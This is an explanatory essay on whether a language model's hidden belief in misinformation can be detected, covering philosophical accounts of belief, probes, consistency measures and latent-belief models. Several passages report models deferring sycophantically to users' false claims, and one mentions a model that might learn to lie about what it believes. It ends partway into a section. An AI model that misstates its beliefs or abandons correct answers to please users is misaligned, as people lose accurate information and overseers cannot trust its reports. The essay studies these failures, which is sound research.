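# Can a language model's hidden belief in misinformation be detected before it appears in answers?

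## What does it mean for a language model to believe a falsehood it does not state?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. It learns to do this from very large collections of human writing, which contain rumours, outdated science and deliberate falsehoods as well as accurate information. A model can absorb a false claim from this writing but repeat it only when a question is worded in certain ways, or never in ordinary use. Researchers who study the safety and inner workings of these models want to find such claims early, so they need some idea of what it means for a model to believe one.

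A case in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it can be to tell what a model believes. The researchers further trained Llama 3.3 70B on machine-written documents that all assumed gravity follows an inverse cube law. (Gravity actually follows an inverse square law, so doubling the distance between two bodies reduces their attraction to a quarter, not an eighth.) Afterwards, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed the same model, with no further training, a text that stated the law and asked what was false in it, the model picked out the law. Two users who each saw only one of these answers could have reached opposite conclusions about what the model believed.

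### How a language model produces an answer

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a language model processes text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a long series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's list separately. The list that a layer computes for a token is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's activation for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

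The program writes an answer by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running again. Picking the token is called sampling, and it usually involves chance. A model that gives "cube" a probability of 0.6 and "square" 0.4 will produce both over many runs, even though the model itself hasn't changed. The probabilities are therefore a better guide to what the model believes than a single answer is.

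Training sets the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. In pretraining, the model predicts how passages of existing text continue, and after each prediction the weights are adjusted slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Finetuning is further training for a narrower purpose. In its best-known form, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. Training on the gravity documents was also finetuning, but it used the same method as pretraining.

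A model's weights are fixed after training, while its activations are computed anew for each text. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) connects this difference to an old philosophical distinction between dispositional beliefs and occurrent judgments. A dispositional belief is available even when inactive, as when a sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. An occurrent judgment is one that somebody is making right now. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, dispositional beliefs would lie in the weights and occurrent judgments in the activations. On this view, if the retrained model believes in the inverse cube law, the belief is always in its weights. A physics problem brings it into the activations, but a request for criticism may not.

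### Accounts of belief and the gravity case

Whether the retrained model believes the inverse cube law depends partly on what belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer would. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares belief to a personality trait. Being extraverted means tending to behave, feel and think in an extraverted way, whatever arrangement of neurons produces those tendencies. Similarly, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them and recoil at the sight of them. Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the relevant tendencies, but most people doubt that current models have any, so he proposes "belief*" for machines, which leaves consciousness out. A language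 model has a belief* in a claim if it consistently outputs the claim when asked, often outputs it when it is relevant to another topic, and rarely outputs its negation or professes ignorance. The model must also commonly draw the straightforward conclusions that follow from the claim and matter to the answer, and maintain this whole pattern unless it meets new evidence.

The gravity model does well on part of this list. Slocum and colleagues found that false beliefs about gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The model does badly on negation and stability, because a request for criticism is enough to make it reject the false law, even though the request contains no new evidence about gravity. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* calls such cases "in-between" cases, where it is neither quite right to ascribe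 the belief nor quite right to deny it. His *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives the human example of a person who sincerely asserts that all races are intellectually equal but whose conduct suggests otherwise. In both cases, the explicit verdict is correct, but the false claim shows in behavior when the topic is something else.

Interpretationism, whose best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This formulation is Goldstein and Lederman's, quoted by Smolin and Wilder in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). The hypothesis that the model believes in the cube law predicts the physics answers but not the criticism. The hypothesis that it believes in the square law and is humouring its trainers predicts the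 criticism, but leaves unclear why the model would use the cube law in a problem where nobody asked for it. A hybrid, on which it believes one law when calculating and the other when judging, covers both observations. But each new kind of request may need another clause, and a hypothesis that needs a new clause after every surprise predicts very little. An interpretationist therefore needs to see the model's responses to many more than two requests before deciding what it believes. Whether prediction suffices for belief is also disputed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) separates pure interpretationism, on which it does, from a supplemented kind that adds background conditions, partly because some versions of the pure view might imply that thermometers have beliefs.

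Representationalists identify belief with an internal state that stands for the claim and plays the right part in reasoning and action. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, calls this kind of account "deep" because it identifies belief with some feature that causes the surface pattern of behaviour, while a "superficial" account identifies belief with the pattern itself. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Schwitzgebel, himself an opponent, as estimating that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably hold some kind of representational view. On such a view, the gravity model's two answers are effects of how it has stored the two laws. It may have stored both in the same way, with the request deciding which one it retrieves, or it may have stored the square law as fact and the cube law as something closer to a story. These arrangements could produce the same answers, in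 which case only evidence from inside the model would separate them. This assumes that language models have representations. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that they meet key conditions of the main philosophical theories of representation, though they find the evidence for stable dispositions to act less conclusive.

Representationalists and dispositionalists differ on what counts as evidence of a hidden belief. Davidson restricted his imagined interpreter to evidence from behaviour. The philosopher David Lewis, as Chalmers recounts, allowed his interpreter every physical fact about the person. Lewis's scenario is a thought experiment for people but close to the real situation for language models, since researchers with access to a model can inspect every weight and activation. A representationalist could accept a good enough reading of the activations as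 showing the belief itself, while a dispositionalist would treat it as a prediction of the model's answers and would want to see those answers.

Experiments can use a working definition of belief without choosing between these accounts. On this definition, a belief is a state of the model that makes it treat a claim as true across many tasks and wordings. A hidden belief is one that the model's ordinary answers do not express, or express only under some wordings. Chalmers recommends a similar approach. He speaks of "generalized" attitudes, such as an AI system's models and goals, which can be studied without first settling whether AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees in this generalized sense. Under the working definition, the gravity model holds its false belief to a degree.

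### Four conditions for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The conditions apply to a state together with a method of decoding it, such as a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true.

Accuracy requires that the decoded beliefs be mostly true on questions we would expect the model to get right, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. This matters because models succeed at many tasks, and there is little point in positing beliefs if true beliefs don't help explain that success. But accuracy alone is too weak a requirement. On any list of well-settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners, and a probe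 could be detecting one of those instead.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be consistent with one another. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should receive the same value, and if "Paris is in France" receives a high value, its negation should receive a low one. The method should also work on compound statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A tester can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the statement that it is even or odd should still receive a high value.

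Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects. A method that reads the model's beliefs about the sizes of numbers but fails on the locations of cities would not satisfy it. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that the condition is partly for the investigator's convenience, since a model could in principle track truth in a piecemeal way that nobody can decode. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity from earlier work, which found that truth seems to lie along different directions in activation space even for closely related kinds of statement.

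Use requires that the state affect the model's output in the way a belief should. Their example is a prompt in which it is raining and the model must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. A model that represents umbrellas as keeping people dry picks the umbrella. If a researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the region for false statements, and the model switches to the newspaper, the state was affecting its choice.

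Herrmann and Levinstein use the principle of charity, which Davidson and Lewis both used in their theories of interpretation, to explain how a model can hold a false belief when the conditions for belief begin with accuracy. The false belief is an exception within a system that is accurate overall. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, rather than with monetary policy. They assume the speaker is mostly right about these and work out the language from there. They can later discover that the speaker is wrong about a good deal else. In the same way, a researcher would fit a decoding method on settled facts and only then apply it to the law of gravity.

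This seems right, but it depends heavily on uniformity. The method has to work on the one claim that somebody has tampered with as well as on settled facts, and the tampering may have changed how the model encodes that claim. Herrmann and Levinstein also considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, but rejected this because reasonableness is so hard to test. They make a partial exception for models trained on specially curated or synthetic text, which might form beliefs that are not at all accurate. A model trained on thousands of documents about inverse cube gravity is one example.

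### The case against attributing beliefs

Some philosophers and computer scientists think the concept of belief doesn't apply to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who holds that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They reply that this infers how a system works from what it is for. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth in many domains. A program that has to continue millions of factual passages might also come to do so. Whether any model does is an empirical question, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the answer may be no.

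Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise an objection that is harder to answer because it grants that models represent the world. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs. They argue that belief is distinguished by its standard of correctness. A belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself as a head chef. The standard for a pretrained model's internal states is how well they help to fit the training text, and a false but simpler picture of the world would meet that standard better if it fitted the text better. A pretrained model that absorbed a popular myth would therefore have made no mistake, because it would have correctly learned what people write.

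Hofweber and colleagues do not extend this verdict to every model. Finetuning that rewards truthful answers can give the internal states a new function, and with it the standard that belief requires. They suggest that a camera feed, or training text selected for its truth, can do the same. They concede that human raters reward what they think is true, which is not always what is true. It is unclear which standard applies to the gravity model's new state, because its developers had finetuned the model as a conversational assistant before Slocum and colleagues trained it to predict false documents. The answer may matter little to someone who wants to catch the error, since a wrong law in an engineering calculation does the same damage under either standard.

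Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that model outputs have no literal meaning. They claim that all linguistic meaning depends on intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have no attitudes of the right kind. For example, when a person says that a bat is stuck in the window, the speaker's intention settles whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. On their view, a model that printed the inverse cube law would have asserted nothing. The premise most open to challenge is that models lack the right attitudes. Interpretationists, who ascribe attitudes wherever doing so predicts behaviour well, have no reason to accept it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how the question of meaning connects to the question of attitudes.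 They first defend the view that models, like libraries, pass on meaning that humans created, and then argue that cases in which a model seems to refer to something new are a problem for that view. Those cases would be easier to explain if models had beliefs and intentions of their own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from model outputs, so even on their view it would matter which falsehoods a model is liable to print.

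A more practical objection is that models' answers are too unstable. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then correctly said cobalt by the end of the same reply. He concluded that models did not in general meet the conditions for belief*, though he allowed that they were very stable on common knowledge. This objection is somewhat weaker now that models have improved. In 2026, Smolin and Wilder found that a single number, inferred from some of a capable model's answers, predicts its other answers well, but that this works much less well for less capable models.

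Their work also raises the question of whether the believer is the model itself, one running instance of it, or a persona it has taken on. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours an entity tied to a particular conversation and its memory, and credits it with "quasi-beliefs". The choice has practical consequences for misinformation, because a falsehood in the weights is present in every conversation, while one the model picked up from a web page during a conversation is present only in that conversation.

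People who are willing to speak of a model's beliefs disagree about how to study them. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to match internal states with beliefs are too fragile, and that interpretation should rest on behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, observe that behaviour alone cannot prove belief, because training can teach a model to talk as if it believed. Both points seem correct, which is a reason to use internal and behavioural evidence together.

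### What can look like a false belief

A model can give a wrong answer about gravity without believing the wrong law. It may not know the law, in which case its probabilities are spread over several answers, its answers vary from run to run, and nothing else it writes depends on any of them. A guess is harder to distinguish from a belief, because a model that has to choose between two options will usually favor one. But this preference tends to disappear when the options are swapped or the question is asked in another form, and the model does not use the favored answer in calculations.

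A lie requires a belief that contradicts it. A lying model would treat the square law as true in its own processing but output the cube law. A hidden belief could take the reverse form, in which the model treats the cube law as true but denies it. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a belief by the probabilities that a model gives to "yes" and "no", but they say this will not work for a model that has learned to lie.

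A model may also state a falsehood it doesn't believe because it is playing a role or accepting a supposition. If an exam question begins "suppose that gravity follows an inverse cube law", a model will answer using that law even if it believes the correct one. Slocum and colleagues tested whether training a model to pretend leads it to believe. They trained a model on conversations whose instructions described a set of claims as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without those instructions, the trained model showed no sign of believing the claims. But when they trained on documents with a notice at the top saying that the contents were false, the model still came to believe the more plausible claims. Training a model to pretend that a claim is true therefore seems less likely to instill the belief than training it on text labeled as false.

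The last of these is agreement with the user or with the most recent source. Slocum and colleagues gave an unaltered model a simulated web search that returned a detailed false account, and the model often agreed with it. For most kinds of claim, this happened about as often as the retrained models returned to the truth when the search gave a true account. So if a model changes its answer once after a confident correction, that is little evidence of what it believed before.

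Under criticism, the retrained models typically disowned only the least plausible of their implanted claims. This suggests that the gravity model had kept some belief in the square law, and that the request to find what was false in the text brought it out. Such a request implies that something is false, so the model may have merely complied. But if that were the full explanation, the retrained models should have disowned their other false claims just as easily. "In-between" therefore seems a fairer description of the gravity case than mere compliance.

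### Three meanings of "before it surfaces"

Detecting a belief before it appears in an answer could mean detecting it earlier while the model is computing that answer, earlier in the model's training, or before anyone asks the question that would reveal it. Success in one sense does not imply success in the others.

Within one computation, information flows from earlier layers and tokens to later ones, so the activations may already favour the false answer before the model produces it. To show this, a researcher needs a reading from before the answer that predicts it better than the wording of the question alone does. Some wordings draw false answers more often than others, and a probe can learn to recognise the wording. An intervention of the umbrella kind would then show whether the answer depended on those activations. If a model reasons at length before answering, an early reading may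 go out of date. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs shift meaningfully during deliberation, although Slocum and colleagues, looking at implanted claims, found that models reversed their position while reasoning in no more than a tenth of cases. Detection in this sense gives very short notice, but enough to block or flag an answer.

Earlier in training means at an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through. The evidence would come from asking the same questions and taking the same internal measurement at a series of checkpoints, and finding that the measurement moves towards the false claim while the answers still look correct. This comparison can easily favour the internal measurement by accident. A model's most likely answer can stay correct while the probability of the false one rises from 5 to 40 per cent, so a probe that detects the change before the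 most likely answer changes has beaten only a crude measure of behaviour. The model's way of encoding truth may also drift as its weights change, so that a probe fitted at one checkpoint gives wrong readings at the next. Herrmann and Levinstein distinguish belief change during training from belief change within a conversation, and think it far from clear how stable one should expect beliefs to be during training.

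In the remaining sense, the model already holds the belief when training ends, but nobody has asked a question that brings it out. A tester who had only asked the gravity model to criticise texts would have seen sound physics every time. To detect the belief, the tester must predict from those harmless exchanges, or from the activations behind them, that the model will use the cube law when given a physics problem. The tester should commit to the prediction before posing the problem, and should repeat the test with many claims that the model does not believe, to count the false alarms. This does not require looking inside the model, since a clever set of indirect questions might work as well as a probe. But the tester must already have thought of gravity. Without a list of suspect claims, they need a method that generates candidates itself, and the natural way to test such a method is on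 a model in which someone else has implanted a falsehood and kept it secret.

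## How much does a model believe a claim when its answers change with the wording?

If a model affirms a claim under one wording and denies it under another, it may have no belief about the claim, a weak belief, or a firm one that some wordings fail to bring out. Telling these apart takes many answers and some idea of how each wording affects the answers.

In *Reliability Check*, Khatun and Brown (2023) ran an early test on a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They collected 1,268 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, common misconceptions, stereotypes and claims from fiction, and asked the model about each one in four ways. The first prompt asked "Is this true?" and the second added "in the real world". The third addressed the model as a rational being who believes in scientific knowledge, and the fourth began with "I think" and asked whether the user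 was right. The model had to answer yes or no, and the researchers always took the more probable word so that chance didn't affect the answer.

Compared with the plain question, the other wordings changed the model's answer for 3 to 8 per cent of the facts and 13 to 18 per cent of the misconceptions. Khatun and Brown attribute the model's trouble with misconceptions to competing claims in its training text. The model's probabilities gave little indication that its answers would change. Only three of its 480 answers about misconceptions across the four wordings had a probability below 60 per cent, yet the three alternative wordings produced 57 changed answers. A model can therefore give a high probability to "yes" under one wording and to "no" under another. The model agreed with some misconceptions under every wording, including the claim that astronauts seem weightless because they are too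 far away for the Earth's gravity to matter. That claim is a better candidate for a false belief than any on which the answers changed, but the belief would not be hidden, because it already appears in the model's answers.

### Variation in newer models

Consistency has improved since then. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, counts a model as believing something only if it answers several related questions consistently, and larger models passed these checks more often. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models answering a question correctly still often fail on a rewording with the same meaning, and many that fail on the original succeed on a rewording.

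Whether a model corrects a false claim can depend heavily on how the prompt introduces it. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes tests of a small model, Minerva-7B, on falsehoods such as London being the capital of France, with prompts that differed only in how they introduced the falsehood. When the prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model left it uncorrected in 18 of 25 cases. That fell to 3 of 25 when the prompt stated the falsehood openly as a premise, and to 1 of 25 when the prompt put it as a leading question. Answering the question about inhabitants without a correction doesn't show that the model believed London was the capital of France, since it usually corrected such claims when the prompt drew attention to them.

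Text that never mentions a false claim can still make a model more likely to accept it. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models judged claims about wind energy after reading passages on unrelated subjects. All five accepted more false claims than they did without the passages, and acceptance rose by roughly 4 to 27 percentage points depending on the claim. Acceptance of false claims rose by 14 points more than acceptance of their true counterparts.

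A model's agreement also depends on how general the claim is. In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) gave four openly available models 126 items from psychological surveys that measure a conspiratorial outlook in people. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), the models averaged 3.8 on items about the truth being hidden from the public but only 2.2 on items about UFOs and aliens. A test that asked only about aliens would have made the models look sceptical. However, the scores are hard to interpret as beliefs because the study used a method in which the model predicts how a person would respond to a survey. A moderate score might therefore be the model's estimate of what people think.

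### What can change an answer while the belief stays the same

A model may need to be more confident to say "yes" under one wording than under another. When Khatun and Brown appealed to scientific knowledge, GPT-3 sometimes denied a true statement for lack of scientific evidence, but gave that evidence when they used another wording. The appeal to science seems to have raised the model's standard for agreeing without changing its belief. A looser standard could explain part of the wind-energy result. If the unrelated passages made the models more likely to agree with any claim, acceptance of false claims would rise more than acceptance of true ones, because a model that already accepts nearly every true claim can't accept many more.

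Some rewordings change the question itself. GPT-3 agreed that hobbits live in Middle-earth when asked whether this was true and disagreed when asked whether it was true in the real world. Both answers are right, so the difference isn't evidence of how firmly the model believes anything. A tester has to remove such pairs before counting disagreements.

The format of the answer matters too. When GPT-3 was asked for one word, it denied under all four wordings that men typically earn more than women in the same job. When it could write freely, it agreed under three of them and gave supporting arguments. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on text that gave twelve countries the wrong capitals, then asked it for those capitals. When they requested only the city's name and accepted only a bare name as an answer, they counted one false capital out of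 twelve. When they also accepted full sentences, they counted six in the same replies. When they asked for a sentence instead, the model gave eleven. The strictest count alone would have made Llama seem to have resisted the false training almost completely. A second model with the same training, Gemma-2-9B, gave eleven or twelve false capitals by every count.

A model's answers also vary by chance when the wording stays the same. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), several models estimated probabilities repeatedly under a standard prompt and then under a prompt that mentioned a different scoring rule. Repeated answers to the standard prompt typically varied by about 0.10, and changing the prompt moved the estimates only slightly more, by about 0.12 on average. The two figures were nearly equal for DeepSeek, but for Llama the change of prompt had more than twice the effect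 of chance. A tester therefore has to repeat each wording several times before attributing a difference to the wording.

The remaining influence is deference to the user. GPT-3 tended to agree with the user when the prompt began with "I think". *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that when a query seeks information, models typically give fewer explicit refutations of the false statement in it as the phrasing becomes more sycophantic. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a model that defers has often stopped believing the truth, rather than just saying what the user wants to hear. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when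 it came from the user. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see the answer, instead of the user, also made little difference. If they were merely being polite, they should have gone back to the correct answer when the user wouldn't see it.

This result weakens the politeness explanation without ruling it out, because a habit of agreeing learned in training might operate whether or not a user is watching. Still, it suggests that a model that repeats a user's mistake may really have changed its belief for the length of the conversation. Resistance to users is also a poor measure of how strongly a model believes a particular claim. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. But Opus 5 also followed suggestions from credible sources much less often than Sonnet 5 (27 per cent against 98 per cent),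 even though half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct and would have improved its answer. Opus 5 therefore seems harder to sway whatever the claim.

### Inferring one belief from many answers

Smolin and Wilder offer a way to estimate a language model's belief even when its answers change with the wording. They assume that for each case the model has a latent belief, a single number z between 0 and 1, and that z is the only thing connecting its answers to different prompts about that case. Each prompt has its own mapping from z to an answer. If this is right, an observer who has learned these mappings can infer z from some of the answers and predict the others.

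The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the scientific domain, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average outcome.

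The model answered 16 prompts about every case. One asked for a probability, two asked for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decision prompts came in matched sets. For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. Another described missing a sick patient as twice as bad as screening a healthy one, and another described a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one point otherwise. In all of these, the answer should switch to "yes" at a probability of one third, so any difference in the model's answers comes from the framing.

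For a yes-or-no prompt, the equation that links the answer to the belief is

logit Pr(yes | z) = a + b · logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero when p is one half, positive above that and negative below. Each prompt has its own a, which measures how easily it draws a "yes", and its own b, which must be positive and measures how closely the answers follow the belief. The chance of a "yes" is one half when logit(z) equals −a/b, and that value of z is the prompt's decision threshold. For the prompt that asks for a probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the reported numbers scatter around z itself, which fixes the scale.

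Suppose z is 0.6, so that logit(z) is about 0.41. With b = 2 and a = 0, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.81, and the model answers "yes" 69 per cent of the time. With b = 2 and a = −1.5, it is −0.69, and the model answers "yes" 33 per cent of the time. One user would usually get a "yes" and the other a "no" from the same belief, because it lies between the two prompts' thresholds of 0.5 and about 0.68. The wording would matter less if the belief were stronger. At z = 0.9, the model answers "yes" 99 per cent of the time to the first prompt and 95 per cent to the second. If the equation is right, frequent disagreement between reasonable wordings is a sign of a middling belief, which fits Khatun and Brown's finding that answers flipped more often on misconceptions than on facts.

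An observer has to infer z from the model's answers. Suppose the model says "yes" to the prompt with a = 0 and "no" to the prompt with a = −1.5, and z can only be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, each equally likely beforehand. The probability of this pair of answers is 15 per cent if z is 0.3, 46 per cent if it is 0.6, and 5 per cent if it is 0.9. Dividing 46 by the sum of the three gives a 70 per cent probability that z is 0.6. The model should then say "yes" to a new prompt with a = 1 and b = 2 about 75 per cent of the time, and the observer can check whether it does. Smolin and Wilder make the same calculation with every value of z from 0 to 1, after estimating a and b for each prompt from other cases.

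Smolin and Wilder tested the method by inferring z from a model's reports of likelihood and using it to predict the model's decisions, and then by doing the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. For the strongest models, predictions remained accurate for framings and domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the equation. They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, which would have improved the predictions if, say, a model had one disposition for talking about a case and another for acting on it. The second number barely changed the accuracy of the predictions.

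The method also separates how strongly a model believes a claim from how much confidence it needs before acting on it. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described another way, while the strongest model showed little such difference. For the best models, directly asking for a probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so this one question may often be enough.

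These results concern uncertain events, though, not misinformation. The prompt contained the evidence about the patient or the game, an intermediate degree of belief was often reasonable, and the model had no reason or training to conceal it. A model's belief in a vaccine myth would come from its training data, and later training may have taught it to deny the myth when asked. Concordance is also measured over a whole set of cases. If a model's answers about 499 claims fitted the equation well and its answers about the one myth the tester cared about did not, the score would barely change.

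### Checking neighbouring facts

A simpler measure of belief is self-consistency, the share of repeated answers to one question that agree with one another. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can be perfectly self-consistent on a question and still change its answer when given misleading context. Qwen3-30B answered 995 questions correctly in all 30 attempts, but adding misleading context reduced its accuracy on those questions to 33.8 per cent. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until the context included several other speakers agreeing on Jacob Palis.

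Xu and colleagues propose to look at what else the model knows in the vicinity of a fact. Their measure, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, combines the answers to the target question with the answers to m related questions:

S = p(target) × [p(1) × p(2) × … × p(m)]^(1/m)

Here p(target) is the share of attempts in which the model answers the target question correctly, and p(1) to p(m) are the same shares for the related questions. The related questions cover what the fact presupposes, what follows from it and what belongs to the same topic. Each of the 2,000 facts in the dataset has about eight of them. Suppose a model always answers the target question correctly and answers four related questions correctly in 90, 90, 80 and 20 per cent of attempts. The product of those four shares is 0.1296, and the score is its fourth root, 0.6. An ordinary average would be 0.7. The root of the product is more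 sensitive to a low share, and the score is zero if the model never answers one of the related questions correctly.

To test the measure, Xu and colleagues took facts that four models had answered with perfect self-consistency and compared the 35 per cent with the highest scores to the 35 per cent with the lowest. They then exposed the models to simulated peers who favoured a wrong answer or talked about it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 19 per cent on the high-scoring facts, which were better connected, and by 23 to 29 per cent on the low-scoring ones. The measure may partly reflect familiarity, since Xu and colleagues note that models tend to treat obscure knowledge as unconnected. When the researchers asked Qwen3 to reconsider its first answer, the fall for low-scoring facts shrank from 29 to 16 per cent, so the model had evidently not lost all the facts it first got wrong.

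### Scoring belief in a falsehood

Neighbor-Consistency Belief counts only correct answers, so it would have to change to measure belief in a false claim. The tester would instead count answers that agree with the false claim. The tester would also need related questions whose answers depend on whether the claim is true, because many facts near a claim are the same either way. Isaac Newton published on gravity whichever law holds, so a tester can't use a question about him to find out whether a model believes in inverse cube gravity. A question about the strength of gravity at three times the distance is much more useful, since the answer is a ninth of the original strength under the true law and a twenty-seventh under the false one.

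Even with the right questions, the formula would miss a hidden belief, because p(target) would be close to zero and so would the score, however often the model uses the claim elsewhere. It would be better to report the two parts separately, since a hidden belief should produce a low rate of false answers to the direct question and a high rate on the related questions. An ordinary average would also suit the related questions better than the root of a product. A false belief in an otherwise accurate model will clash with some well-known facts, and one clash should not cancel all the other evidence. Claims that the model does not believe again supply the baseline, because arithmetic mistakes will sometimes produce a twenty-seventh even without the belief.

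The latent belief model needs less alteration, since z can stand for a language model's belief that a claim is true instead of its belief that a patient is ill. The tester would estimate a and b for each prompt from several hundred claims, including some that the language model accepts, some that it rejects and some that it is unsure about, and then apply the prompts to the suspect claim. However, the stated probability fixes the scale of z. If a language model denies a myth when asked but relies on it in its decisions, its stated probability will be low and its decisions will imply a higher one. No single z can reproduce both, so the estimate will match neither. The misfit is then more informative than the estimate, and a tester should look at the errors claim by claim. If a language model plays a role consistently, all its answers may fit one z, but that z will describe the role's belief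 and not the model's own.

Probabilities give a finer measure than counts of answers. For example, one can subtract the log-probability of the false answer from that of the true one. But such a measure still describes the model under only one wording.

### Whether models have core beliefs

Another way to gauge how firmly a model holds a belief is to see what it takes to make the model abandon it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for beliefs that a model would keep even when it could not answer an argument against them. They call a belief core if many other beliefs depend on it. A person can be certain of a belief that isn't core, such as what they had for breakfast.

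Sokol and colleagues tested whether models would keep affirming that the Earth is round, that two and two make four, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Each conversation began with a false statement, such as that the Earth is flat, which the model rejected. The user then worked through 20 challenges, none of which contained evidence about the claim. Some appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a language model cannot verify anything it has learned, or used the model's earlier concessions against it. The researchers tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, and every model gave way in at least one conversation. The newer models held out longer. Some resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on their predecessors, but yielded to arguments about whether they could know anything.

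This result is weaker than it first appears. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it either suspended judgment or endorsed the falsehood, and they recorded this at a given turn even if it happened in only one of five runs. They did not put trivial beliefs through the same conversations, so the experiment cannot show whether the models protected the shape of the Earth more than they would have protected a minor fact. They did not test people either. Although they excluded openly hypothetical answers, they acknowledge that a model could have been accommodating the user without saying so. One DeepSeek model accepted a flat Earth when a user asked it to take a risk and do so, just between the two of them. Asking it then to plan a flight from Chile to Australia would have helped show whether it had adopted the belief or was only going along with the user. The experiment shows that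 basic knowledge in these models is not absolutely protected, but it provides much less evidence about how strongly the models believed any of it.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, found more dramatic instability, though in a secret choice rather than a factual belief. They told a model to pick one of ten numbers in secret and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every turn they copied the conversation and asked the copy which number the model had picked. GPT-4o's choice changed in 43 per cent of turns on average, even with randomness set to zero, and most models changed their choice at least once in every game. Nothing in training favours a particular number, and the model had not written one down, so there may never have been a choice for it to remember. By contrast, training has fixed facts such as the capital of France in the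 weights. Still, the model's yes-or-no answers could remain consistent with one another while its number changed, so a run of consistent answers does not prove that one stable state produced them.

### When a single number misdescribes the model

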